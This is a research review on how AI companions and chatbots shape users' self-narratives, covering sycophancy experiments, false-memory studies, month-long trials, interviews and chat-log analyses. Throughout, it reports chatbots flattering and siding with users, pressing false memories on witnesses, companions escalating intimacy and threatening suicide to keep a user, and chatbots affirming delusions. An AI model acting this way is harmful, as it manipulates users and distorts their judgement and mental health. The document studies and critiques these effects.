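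However, friendly chatbots don't always improve people's opinion of themselves. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes* (2026), about 50 people had a series of friendly chats with an AI and spent a separate period writing in a journal. Their self-esteem was slightly lower after the chats than after the journal (2.63 against 2.72). This difference may be noise, since it only just reached statistical significance and a Bayesian analysis found the data about equally likely whether or not there was a real difference. Other measures of well-being did not differ. Unlike Li and colleagues' experiment, this study measured self-esteem after repeated chats, but it suggests that writing about oneself is a hard comparison for any chatbot to beat.

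Li and colleagues also found that participants who aligned more enjoyed the conversation more, and they suggest that designers might choose a chatbot's traits so that users come to resemble it and enjoy the conversation more. That assumes alignment causes enjoyment. People who enjoyed the conversation could equally have given more positive answers to all the questions that followed. Li and colleagues also warn that someone could deliberately build a submissive or anxious chatbot to make users see themselves that way. This would work only if people align with a chatbot's traits and are not simply responding to its approval.

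This experiment bears on only one of the three ways a self-narrative can go wrong, which is redirection. If alignment is real, the chatbot shifted people's beliefs about their traits slightly towards its own. The researchers did not measure self-concept clarity, ask participants for their life stories or give them evidence against their beliefs about themselves, so they could not have detected an unstable or a rigid narrative. Even "redirected" is a strong word for this change, because a woman can rate herself two points more cheerful than she did ten minutes earlier and still tell the same story about her life.

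### Taking the user's side

Agreement has a larger effect than personality, at least on how people see a quarrel. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often chatbots take the user's side. Across several collections of questions and statements, 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One collection consisted of 2,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they were in the wrong and other users told them they were. The models sided with the posters 51% of the time.

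The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a conflict from their own life, such as a time they had excluded someone, and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, the researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

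Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been on a scale from 1 to 7. Those with the agreeable version rated themselves about one point higher than those with the critical version, and were about half a point less willing to make amends. They also trusted their chatbot more, and their stated likelihood of using it again for similar questions was 13% higher.

In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined that they had done something Reddit users had condemned, then read a single reply that either defended or criticised them. The agreeable reply raised people's sense of being right by 2.07 points in one experiment and 1.55 in the other. The effect may have been smaller in the live chats because people hold firmer views about their own quarrels than about imaginary ones. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of those who had read criticism apologised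 or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read agreement.

The effect does not seem to depend on a companion's warmth. Cheng and colleagues wrote some replies in the style of a close friend and others in a neutral, machine-like style, but the style made no difference to how right participants felt. Telling participants that a person or an AI had written the reply made no difference either, although they trusted the supposed human more. If that holds for longer relationships, a dry but agreeable office assistant could confirm Ruth's version of her marriage as effectively as a companion with a name and an invented past.

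People who thought the adviser was objective were more strongly affected, as Osler would predict, since she thinks users defer to chatbots because they seem impartial. But the researchers measured this impression and did not vary it, so some readers may have called a reply objective because they liked its verdict. The evidence on that is mixed. In the live chats, participants described both versions of the chatbot as objective or fair about equally often, but in Rathje and colleagues' political conversations, people considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased.

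None of these experiments included a neutral chatbot, which is their main weakness. They compare approval with condemnation, so part of the one-point difference may be due to the critical version making people feel worse about what they had done. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. They also checked that their agreeable version endorsed users about as often as commercial models do, so the critical version is the unusual one. For Ruth, the difference that matters is between an ordinary chatbot and a candid friend. A candid friend would probably fall between the two versions, so that difference is likely to be smaller than a point.

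"Dependence" in the paper's title is also stronger than the evidence for it. Participants said they would be more likely to use the chatbot again, but nobody observed whether they did. (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, have since run a three-week study.)

Someone who is surer that she was right to leave a cousin off a guest list has not changed her self-concept. The link to self-concept is indirect and comes from the measure of willingness to make amends. One of its three questions was whether participants agreed that "I should change certain aspects of myself" so that the same thing would not happen again. That is close to asking whether they are open to revising their view of themselves. The researchers combined it with questions about apologising and putting things right, so the published result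 doesn't show how answers to that question changed.

These findings give some support to the worry that constant agreement makes people's stories rigid. The agreeable chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view, which can keep a story from changing. But participants who were surer after one conversation might still have been able to change their minds, and Cheng and colleagues did not test how they responded to evidence that the other person had a point.

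### False memories

Chatbots can also change what people remember. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) describes an experiment on witness interviews. Participants answered questions, some of them misleading, about a robbery they had seen. One group answered on a survey form, another talked to a scripted chatbot, and a third talked to a chatbot that used a language model to compose its replies.

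*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* reports that false memories made up 21.6% of responses in the survey group, 26.8% with the scripted chatbot and 36.4% with the language model. A week later, the figure for the language model was 36.8%, so the false memories had not faded. The language model probably had a greater effect partly because it could respond to doubt. When a witness was unsure whether one of the robbers had a tattoo, it kept trying to persuade them that he did.

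These findings have limited relevance to a person's self-narrative. The researchers set the chatbot up to mislead people, and the memories were about strangers participants had no reason to care about. Ruth has been telling the story of how she left music college for more than twenty years, so a chatbot is unlikely to convince her that she stayed.

Details are probably more vulnerable. In the earlier example, a garbled note led Ruth's companion to ask whether she was misremembering that her teacher begged her to stay. This is much like asking a witness a misleading question, though it came from an error, not a plan. The answer could matter a good deal, because if the teacher begged her to stay, Ruth gave up a promising career, and if nobody tried to stop her, perhaps she had never been very good.

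Accepting the false version would change the direction of Ruth's life story. The witness experiment counted false memories of one event, so it doesn't show whether her doubt would spread to other memories, as in narrative gaslighting. Ruth has an advantage over the witnesses if she thinks to ask her sister, who may remember what the teacher said.

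## Trials and surveys that follow users for weeks

One short chat may move people's ratings of their own traits by a point or so, but no published trial seems to have repeated the chats for a month to see whether the shift grows. Researchers have followed chatbot users for three or four weeks, in one case about 2,000 of them, but mainly to study loneliness, dependence and well-being. The most direct evidence on self-concept clarity in companion users comes from a single survey, in which more attached users reported clearer self-concepts.

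### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the largest trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 UK adults, matched to the census by age, gender and race, and asked them to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 91% reached the end.

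The researchers varied how strongly the chatbot behaved as if it wanted a relationship, creating five versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions joked, expressed simulated feelings, claimed experiences of their own and showed interest in the user. To create the versions, the researchers used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to or subtracted from the model's internal calculations in different amounts to push its replies towards or away from a trait. They chose this over written instructions, which would have been simpler, because a user can persuade a chatbot to ignore its instructions. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either their emotional lives or UK policy, and gave half of them a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations.

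Participants at first found the warm versions more engaging by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4. Sadness when the week's conversations ended was 6 points higher with the warm versions and rose over the month, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. People also felt better understood by the warm versions (10 points), though this feeling faded, and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future (6 points). Most of these effects peaked with a moderately warm version, and Kirk and colleagues estimate that typical models released in 2025 were already fairly close to that level of warmth.

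The warm and cold groups ended the month with the same emotional health, and their social health differed by 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. People who had discussed their emotions all month had slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations, than those who had debated policy.

Kirk and colleagues treat falling enjoyment of the chatbot, combined with rising sadness at parting from it, as early signs of dependence. They found this pattern in 23% of participants, and estimate that warm versions produce one extra case for every 23 users. "Dependency" seems a strong word for it, because their main classification uses only the direction of each trend. Someone who enjoyed the chatbot slightly less over time and felt slightly sadder at parting would count.

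The closest the trial came to measuring sense of self was a picture scale called Inclusion of Other in the Self. Participants chose, from seven pairs of overlapping circles, the one that best showed how close they were to the chatbot. Despite its name, the scale measures closeness, not what people believe about themselves. Someone might choose heavily overlapping circles for a sister and still have a clear sense of who they are. The scale's results are not among the trial's main findings.

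Two other results bear indirectly on the proposed mechanisms. Participants clearly noticed whether their chatbot had a memory, but memory made almost no difference to how much they liked it or how attached they became. Stored notes may therefore matter less to the strength of the bond than many people assume, although they could still redirect a user's story. The steering vector also made the model much more sycophantic. In the researchers' tests, its sycophancy score rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest, though these tests covered a slightly wider range of settings than the trial. The trial therefore can't separate the effects of warmth from those of agreement, which was what changed how people judged themselves in the experiments on quarrels.

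### Trials that compared other things

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 28-day trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The 981 people in the final sample used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for about five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

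Loneliness fell slightly over the month, but so did the time participants spent with other people. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. Participants given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier and less dependent on the chatbot than those who chose freely. Both differences were under a tenth of a point, on a scale of 1 to 4 for loneliness and 1 to 5 for dependence.

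That seems to contradict Kirk and colleagues, whose participants relied on the chatbot more when they discussed their emotions. But the comparison groups differed, and Kirk and colleagues counted acting on the chatbot's advice as reliance. People who discuss their problems will get more advice to act on than people who debate policy.

Fang and colleagues also found that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end of the trial. Although the trial was randomised, it did not assign how long people used ChatGPT, so this result is a correlation. Lonelier people may have talked to it more.

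None of the trial's four outcomes concerned the self. Its personal topics, which included what participants were grateful for, resembled those in the nine-minute experiment on trait ratings, and both studies used GPT-4o. If the researchers had added a trait questionnaire at the start and end of the trial, they could have tested whether the small shift seen in that experiment accumulates over a month.

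Isolating the effect of chatting with a companion requires a comparison group that doesn't use a chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 people spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika or playing word games. Overall, Replika had no significant effect on participants' social health or relationships. People who saw it as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends, but the measure did not separate help from harm. The researchers also could not randomly assign how humanlike people found Replika, so this link may not be causal. They recorded personality and self-esteem on the first day, but neither was a planned outcome.

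*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) shows why a control group matters. People felt less lonely over a week of daily chats with a companion, but so did the control group, probably because of the repeated questionnaires. The companion users still did better on most days. The outcome measured was again loneliness.

In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), Hwang, Li and colleagues surveyed 303 people who already had AI companions, then invited 110 of them to talk to a plain chatbot called Study Bot once a week for four weeks. About three quarters stayed to the end. From the third week, participants began to see Study Bot more as they saw their own companions. The researchers measured how humanlike, engaging and habit-forming the chatbots seemed, but not how participants saw themselves.

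People may supply much of the relationship themselves, and do so with almost any chatbot that answers. If so, Ruth's companion would be easier to replace than she thinks. But the study had no group that rated Study Bot every week without talking to it, so repeated rating alone may explain some of the convergence, as it did in Izuma and Kakinuma's experiments.

| Trial | Participants | Length | Comparison | Closest measure to the self |
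|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 1,996 began, 1,820 finished | Four weeks | Warmer and colder versions | Felt closeness to the chatbot |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 in the final sample | 28 days | Text or voice; type of topic | None |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 21 days | Replika and word games | Personality and self-esteem, not as planned outcomes |
| Hwang and colleagues | 110 began, about 84 finished | Four weekly sessions | No control group | None |

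A typical participant in the three randomised trials in the table spent two to four hours in total with the chatbot. If Ruth talks to her companion for half an hour a night, she will exceed that total in little over a week. She also chose her companion and wasn't paid to talk to it. Even if the trials had measured participants' sense of self and found no change, that would be weak evidence about the effects of six months of use.

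### Why well-being cannot stand in for the self

The outcomes in these trials don't show what was happening to people's self-narratives, and every score can improve while a companion redirects someone's story. Suppose Ruth had completed the questionnaires in January and again in June. She is less lonely, because her companion answers her every evening. She scores low on dependence, having once left her phone at home for a week without minding. Her well-being has risen. But she now calls leaving music college a sacrifice only because her companion called it one.

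Users can also score badly on the scales in these trials while their sense of self stays stable. For example, a lonely retired lorry driver might talk to a companion about football for four hours a day, neglect his friends, and be wretched if the app closed. He would score as a worrying case on every scale, even though the companion never interprets his character and he describes himself just as he did ten years ago.

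An unstable self-narrative is the outcome most likely to affect these scores, because people who lose track of who they are tend to be distressed. The finding that warm and cold chatbots left people equally healthy is slight evidence that the warm ones did not badly destabilise many people within a month. It is almost no evidence about redirected or rigid self-narratives, because people can be comfortable with either.

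### A survey that did measure clarity

Liu, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of long-term AI virtual companion app use on users' attachment emotions*, surveyed 612 users of companion apps in China. Their questionnaire included five statements about self-concept clarity, such as "I know who I am clearly". Users who were more attached to their companion reported greater clarity, and the link was fairly strong. In the statistical model, a user whose attachment was one standard deviation higher had a clarity score about half a standard deviation higher. More attached users were also less lonely and more satisfied with their lives.

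If attachment to a companion usually made people's self-concepts unstable, we would expect the opposite result. But the result is consistent with attachment redirecting people's self-concepts, since a redirected self-concept can be as clear as any other.

There are also reasons to doubt the data. The survey was open only to people who had used an app for at least six months, but 39% of respondents said they had used theirs for three months or less. The respondents' profile is strange for a group recruited through social media and companion forums. Nearly a quarter were over 65, a quarter had a doctorate, and roughly equal numbers chose each answer to most of the background questions.

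Better evidence that AI can affect self-concept clarity comes from an experiment that didn't involve a companion. Guan (2026), in *Generative AI-assisted self-visualization and self-concept clarity*, asked one group to describe themselves in 80 to 150 words, had ChatGPT turn each description into a picture, and showed it to them for a minute. A second group did the same for a fictional person or another neutral subject, and a third only looked at a ready-made picture. All 246 participants had completed a clarity questionnaire beforehand. Afterwards, those who saw a picture of themselves scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on clarity than the others, and most of the difference remained two or three days later.

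Only the first group had written about themselves, so the writing may have helped more than the picture. Guan included a fourth group who wrote without seeing a picture, but only for an exploratory comparison. Participants who recognised themselves in the image seemed to benefit most, at least straight after the task. But people can recognise themselves in an inaccurate portrait, so a flattering one might work as well as a true one.

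A companion that reflects its user's words back to her every night could have a similar effect, but nobody has tested this over weeks. *Significant Other AI* (2025), a proposal for companions designed to support people's identities, describes the evidence for such support as limited and leaves open how that support affects self-concept clarity.

### Which came first

Going by Kinnvall's argument, an unclear sense of self may lead people to companions rather than result from using them. Self-concept clarity changes slowly, which makes this more plausible. *The Developmental Trajectory and Influencing Factors of Self-Concept Clarity in Chinese Adolescents* cites a meta-analysis in which people's earlier and later scores correlated at 0.75, making self-concept clarity about as stable as personality traits. Much of any gap in clarity between companion users and other people therefore probably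 existed before the users downloaded the app.

Research on short videos, another absorbing technology, supports this. In *Short Video Addiction Risk Transitions Among University Students*, students who began with a clearer self-concept were more likely to remain in a group with fewer signs of addiction. If companions are similar, surveys will make them look more harmful than they are.

Selection can also make companions look better than they are. Liu and colleagues set out to recruit people who had kept using an app for six months. Anyone whose companion left them confused about who they were may have deleted it by then. People who are already sure of themselves might also become attached more easily, because they have less of the fear of being engulfed that some of Laing's patients had.

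Because clarity is stable, a trial can detect small changes in it. My rough estimate, using the standard calculation for a two-group trial and a correlation of 0.75 between starting and final scores, is that Kirk and colleagues had enough participants to detect a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation between the warm and cold versions. They would only have had to add a clarity questionnaire at the start and end.

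Researchers have at least followed people long enough to examine whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* reports a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. People who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, less connected people later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a loss of connection. The researchers call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. A meta-analysis of 21 papers, cited in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, also found links in both directions. Chatbot use and self-concept clarity may well be linked in both directions too, but loneliness can change within weeks of a divorce, so it is a poor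 guide to how quickly clarity would change.

*Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), a Stanford-led study published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI and analysed chat records from 244 participants. Users who were more willing to share sensitive information with their companions tended to have lower well-being, whereas disclosure to other people usually goes with higher well-being. Intense use also went with lower well-being among people with few friends and relatives to turn to, especially if they used chatbots mainly for companionship. But intense users who were proud of their use or found it meaningful had good well-being scores.

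Two of the researchers, Zhang and Zhao, suspect that disclosing to a chatbot helps less because it cannot share anything in return as a person can. This is plausible and fits Giddens's view that trust grows through mutual disclosure. But people going through a divorce, for example, have lower well-being and more to disclose, which would produce the same correlation even if disclosing helped. How much people use companions may not matter much by itself. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users for *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* and found that usage did not directly predict loneliness. Both studies concern how users feel, and neither shows whether confiding in a companion changes how they see themselves.

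### Whether the bond is an attachment

So far "attached" has meant roughly what it means in ordinary speech, but psychologists use the word more strictly. In their sense, a person is attached to someone if she wants to stay close to them, turns to them when distressed, is upset when separated from them, and treats them as a secure base from which to explore the world. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues. They examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that people form meaningful bonds with these machines, but that the studies do not establish either attachment in the strict sense or a distinct behavioural addiction.

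Other reviewers have similar complaints about the idea of addiction. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* notes that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots, although many researchers borrow the criteria for addiction. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some dependence scales may not distinguish emotional need from practical reliance. Someone who uses ChatGPT for every email could score highly without being emotionally attached to it.

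Impram and colleagues' conclusion is a judgement about the evidence, so it does not show that nobody is attached to a chatbot. The records of their original literature search did not survive, so they checked and reconstructed the review's list of studies afterwards and do not present it as exhaustive. Some of the studies concern physical robots, which may produce a different kind of bond.

The review is still a serious problem for at least the strongest form of the claim that a companion anchors a person's sense of self. If a companion must be like the parent in Giddens's account of infancy, the claim requires attachment, which nobody has demonstrated. Kirk and colleagues measured sadness at separation, and one of their questions asked about wanting to discuss problems between sessions, which is close to turning to someone when distressed. Their attachment measures did not cover whether the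 chatbot served as a secure base.

Mitzen's version of the theory does not require attachment, because her aspiring actor need not have been attached to the people who treated him as a waiter. A companion could likewise stabilise Ruth's view of herself without any bond, or change the story she tells about herself if she regards it as an impartial judge of character. The review therefore weakens the prediction that losing a companion will leave most users unsure who they are, but it has little bearing on whether the companion changed them while they had it.

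A secure base should also make a person bolder when away from it. If Ruth's companion were one, she would be more willing to argue with her sister or to spend two weeks among strangers at the summer orchestra course. But in the earlier example, she cancelled her place on the course after talking to her companion about it.

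## What users' accounts and conversation records show

None of those trials asked people to tell the story of their lives. Interviewers have come closer, and conversation records contain parts of that story as users told it to a chatbot. This evidence is more relevant than a loneliness score to a case like Ruth's, but it is easier to misread because most of the people who gave interviews or shared their logs volunteered, and nobody recorded how they saw themselves before they started using a chatbot.

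### Asking ChatGPT whether a life makes sense

Kvietkute and Ness interviewed 16 people aged 20 to 25 in Norway for *Encountering Generative AI* (2025). They recruited through posters on a university campus and accepted only people who regularly used ChatGPT for reflection or other emotionally meaningful purposes. One participant had pasted in a 5,000-word autobiography and asked whether the patterns in it made sense. Participants also asked questions such as "Why do I always fall for unavailable partners?" These are examples of what Osler calls co-construction, because the users chose the events and ChatGPT suggested how to connect them.

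Participants often liked ChatGPT's interpretations without entirely believing them. One said that it had pointed out patterns they hadn't noticed, and that even the far-fetched links made them think. Another complained that it "always tries to find links, even when they might not be there". Both treated the interpretations as suggestions they could reject, so they kept control over how they understood themselves.

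Kvietkute and Ness also distinguish between consulting ChatGPT about a decision and leaving the decision to it. Most participants were somewhere in between. One asked for the arguments and then decided, but another admitted, "Sometimes I just do what it says". The researchers worry that people who start by consulting ChatGPT could come to leave decisions to it out of habit, but a single interview can't test this.

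These interviews count somewhat against the idea that users defer to chatbots because they seem objective. But they would probably miss the most complete cases of deference, because someone who has fully adopted a chatbot's interpretation may forget where it came from. If an interviewer asked Ruth in June what she had learned from her companion, she might mention a way of planning lessons but not the idea that she puts others first, because by then it would seem to her a plain fact about herself.

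Perceived objectivity mattered more to the people interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (Wan and Hwang, 2026). The 26 participants were aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, and had asked an AI how to handle friends, partners or relatives. Several said their friends always took their side and they wanted a neutral opinion. One woman sometimes wondered if she had done something wrong, and felt that only AI would give her an honest answer.

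Cheng and colleagues' comparison of chatbots with people suggests she was mistaken about the AI, but she may still have been right about her friends. Many of the people in that comparison were strangers on Reddit, who are probably harsher than friends. A user could move from biased friends to a biased chatbot and believe the chatbot is impartial.

Wan and Hwang's participants said that AI advice had made them more empathetic and better at communicating, though some expressed self-doubt and a fear of losing their uniqueness. The fear resembles Osler's worry about convergence. The self-doubt is harder to interpret, because doubting that one can apologise to a friend without help is much narrower than doubting who one is. The researchers also suggest that successful users may need AI less as they learn the skills. Ruth, for example, might learn from her companion how to raise a difficult subject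 with her sister, and then do so without its help.

### Room to be someone else

Some users say a chatbot lets them be a person they can't be elsewhere. *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality* (Bhat, 2025) reports an open-ended survey of 344 Character.AI users. One wrote that a character was "the only person I am comfortable being [queer] around". Another said a character was the only one who called them by the name they wanted. Others credited the app with helping them grow or, on some nights, stopping them from hurting themselves.

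These answers fit Leuenberger's hope that companions give people room to explore, but they don't show whether the exploration led to changes in users' lives. A man who first comes out to a chatbot gains a great deal if he tells a friend a month later, and perhaps less if he has still told no one else after five years. One of Bhat's respondents said the app had helped them open up about their fears, but also that they no longer tried to talk to real people.

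Bhat's survey suggests that 89.5% of respondents used characters as mirrors of themselves and 77% struggled to control their use. These percentages are less useful than the quotations because Bhat recruited on two Reddit forums, one of them about recovering from Character.AI, and asked directly about self-understanding and uncomfortable conversations. Bhat also sorted the answers alone. The survey didn't collect ages, so it can't show whether teenagers answered differently from adults. Bhat treats the results as hypotheses.

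A larger study, *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026), used a language model to help analyse 22,374 discussions that people had posted on Character.AI's main Reddit forum without prompting from researchers. It applied identity negotiation theory, which holds that people establish who they are by communicating with others. On this theory, people feel valued if others endorse the self they present, and vulnerable if others are unpredictable. The theory is close to Giddens's account of ontological security.

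Ma and colleagues describe a process in three stages. Users come to the app for reasons such as wanting company or a way into a favourite fictional world. They then work out with the chatbot who each of them will be. Finally, they report feelings such as attachment or embarrassment. Throughout, a user both performs a role and directs the chatbot's performance. For example, she might play an exiled queen and tell off the chatbot, playing her adviser, for forgetting the war.

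However, the paper uses "identity" interchangeably with "character" and "persona". Much of the negotiation is therefore about roles, and playing a villain need not make a user think worse of himself. The researchers also collected the forum's top-ranked posts, which show what the community valued more than what its members usually do. The study is good evidence that users experiment with roles, but it provides little evidence about whether doing so changes their self-narratives.

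Manoli and colleagues help to answer the earlier question of whether praise means much to someone who suspects that the chatbot is following a script. Their interviewees formed deep attachments to chatbots while denying that they had "real" human qualities, a combination the researchers call bounded personhood. One of Bhat's respondents similarly knew that the conversation wasn't real, but said the character had always felt real. So people can apparently be moved by a companion's responses without believing that they come from a person. Neither study shows whether those responses can also support a user's sense of who they are.

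### Companions that press for closeness

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people from seven countries who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats, which helps because interviewees can misremember what a chatbot wrote.

The companions escalated intimacy, adapted closely to the user's point of view and coaxed users into continuing. They also claimed to need the user's care. Some began unwanted sexual conversations or baited users into arguments, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. Chen and Hiniker call these "relationship-based deceptive patterns", designs that benefit the product by using people's wish to look after a relationship.

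A companion that both adapts to a user and threatens her influences her in a more complicated way than one that only agrees. If companions affect users the way the controlling husband in the earlier example affected his wife, the users most at risk of instability may be those whose companions alternate between devotion and hostility. Chen and Hiniker didn't study this, and they asked participants to record particular moments in their diaries, such as a memorable shared activity or a bedtime conversation. The excerpts therefore show that some companions both adapt to users and threaten them, but not how often this happens.

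The same kind of relationship helps some people. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people from a Chinese-language online community who were in romantic relationships with AI. In *The AI Amplifier Effect*, they argue that a companion intensifies its user's existing emotional state, which makes some users better off and others worse off.

This resembles the earlier prediction that constant agreement makes a settled story about oneself rigid and a changeable one less stable. But the idea that AI companions amplify existing tendencies can explain any result, because improvement can be attributed to a user's readiness to improve and decline to her vulnerability. Researchers could test the idea only by assessing people before they start using a companion, and everyone in this study was already in a relationship with an AI.

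### A week of conversations with Claude

Conversation records don't depend on anyone's memory, and they can include people who would never volunteer for an interview. In the largest study of this kind, Sharma and colleagues applied their disempowerment framework to 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer AI service.

To protect users' privacy, the researchers used language models to read the conversations and summarise common patterns. One model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the *potential* for disempowerment in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe in each category. The ratings cover only potential because a transcript seldom shows what a user values or does afterwards. The researchers looked separately for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user regretting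 a message they had sent.

| Category | Example of the severe grade | Share with severe potential | Share with signs that it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a delusional belief | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement distortion | The user relies on the AI for moral judgements in general | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

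Anthropic puts the rate of severe reality distortion at about 1 in 1,300 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential in some category, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Nearly all of Ruth's conversations would be about relationships and lifestyle.

When Claude distorted reality, it was most often about what other people were thinking, but distortions about users' own identity and abilities were also common. Claude rarely invented falsehoods. Usually, the user proposed something and asked for confirmation, Claude confirmed it, and the user built on the answer. In most of these conversations, the distortion got worse over time. This is the excessive affirmation Osler worries about, and it occurred in a general assistant rather than an app sold for companionship.

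The researchers also graded four conditions that might make harm more likely: vulnerability, dependence, attachment, and treating the AI as an authority. Their example of severe attachment is a user who writes, "I don't know who I am without you", which comes close to describing lost ontological security. More than 1 in 10,000 conversations received this grade, which would be at least 150 in the sample. But the grade covers strong attachment combined with an identity bound up with the AI, which does not necessarily mean a lost sense of self, since people in love say such things to each other too.

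In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average where users seemed to have acted against their own values. This difference makes sense because users can't regret a false belief while they still hold it, whereas they can regret a message they have sent. It also supports the earlier argument that user satisfaction is least informative when a companion has changed someone most. Still, people who rate conversations may not be typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a less agreeable reply.

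In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common during 2025, with a sharp rise around June. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether Claude had changed, its users had changed, or different people had started leaving ratings.

The grades are approximate. The grading model came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but there were only four levels, so a grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every correct answer except "severe".

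A more serious limitation for the question of identity is that the study counted conversations rather than people and graded each one in isolation. A rate of one in 1,300 conversations could reflect many people who each had one such conversation or a few people who had hundreds. Like the manipulation tests, the study would also miss a companion that changed Ruth gradually over 180 nights if each night's conversation was unobjectionable.

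### Nineteen people who came to harm

Researchers need a person's full conversation history to see what happens to them over months. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, obtained logs from 19 users who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Some users responded to a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed by AI. In some cases, relatives supplied the logs. The logs contain 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations, so the widely repeated figure of 391,000 refers to messages.

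The logs record drastic changes in how some users saw themselves. One user discussed drugs, psychiatric misdiagnoses and new discoveries in physics with a chatbot, then tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet. Another started by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters. One of the 19 users died by suicide.

Moore and colleagues used a language model to check every message for 28 features. It detected delusional thinking in 15.5% of users' messages. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages and attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. In a sample of 560 messages, the model's labels matched the majority view of human raters 78% of the time.

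Some of the other figures are less dependable. The paper puts the share of sycophantic messages at more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. It also gives both 33% and 17% for how often chatbots encouraged users' violent thoughts. Its definition of sycophancy includes showing understanding by summarising what the user has just said, which therapists routinely do.

After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long as after other messages. Romantic talk may keep people in a conversation, but people may also become romantic when they already intend to stay. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they found only correlations.

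All 19 people showed signs of delusion because the researchers excluded logs that showed none. The study also has no comparison group of people who used chatbots just as heavily and stayed well. Chatbots might tell those people just as often that their ideas are historic, and they might not believe it. Without their logs, we can't tell how much of the harm the flattery caused.

Researchers also cannot tell from a log alone whether the user believed what he wrote. Someone who writes as a prophet may be writing fiction, joking or sincere, and the researchers had to revise their instructions many times before the model could distinguish role play from sincere statements reasonably well. They had other evidence for some participants, because journalists had investigated and confirmed the events described in several logs.

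### Cause, trigger or colour

The best-known case is that of Jaswant Singh Chail. On Christmas Day 2021, when he was 19, he entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a Replika companion he called Sarai. When he told it that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. In 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years, finding that he had thought about killing before he became psychotic. Chail said he wanted revenge for the 1919 Amritsar massacre. He is unlikely to have got that motive from the app, which seems to have confirmed an identity he already had.

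A chatbot could contribute to a delusion in at least three ways. It could shape only the content of the delusion, in someone who would have become ill anyway. It could trigger an episode in someone already vulnerable. Or it could cause a delusion in someone who would otherwise have stayed well.

The first possibility has a long history. Moore and colleagues mention a classic 1919 paper about patients who believed a machine with invisible wires was influencing them. Nobody thinks wires made those patients ill. Similarly, a person who falls ill today may well have delusions about a chatbot simply because chatbots are so widely discussed.

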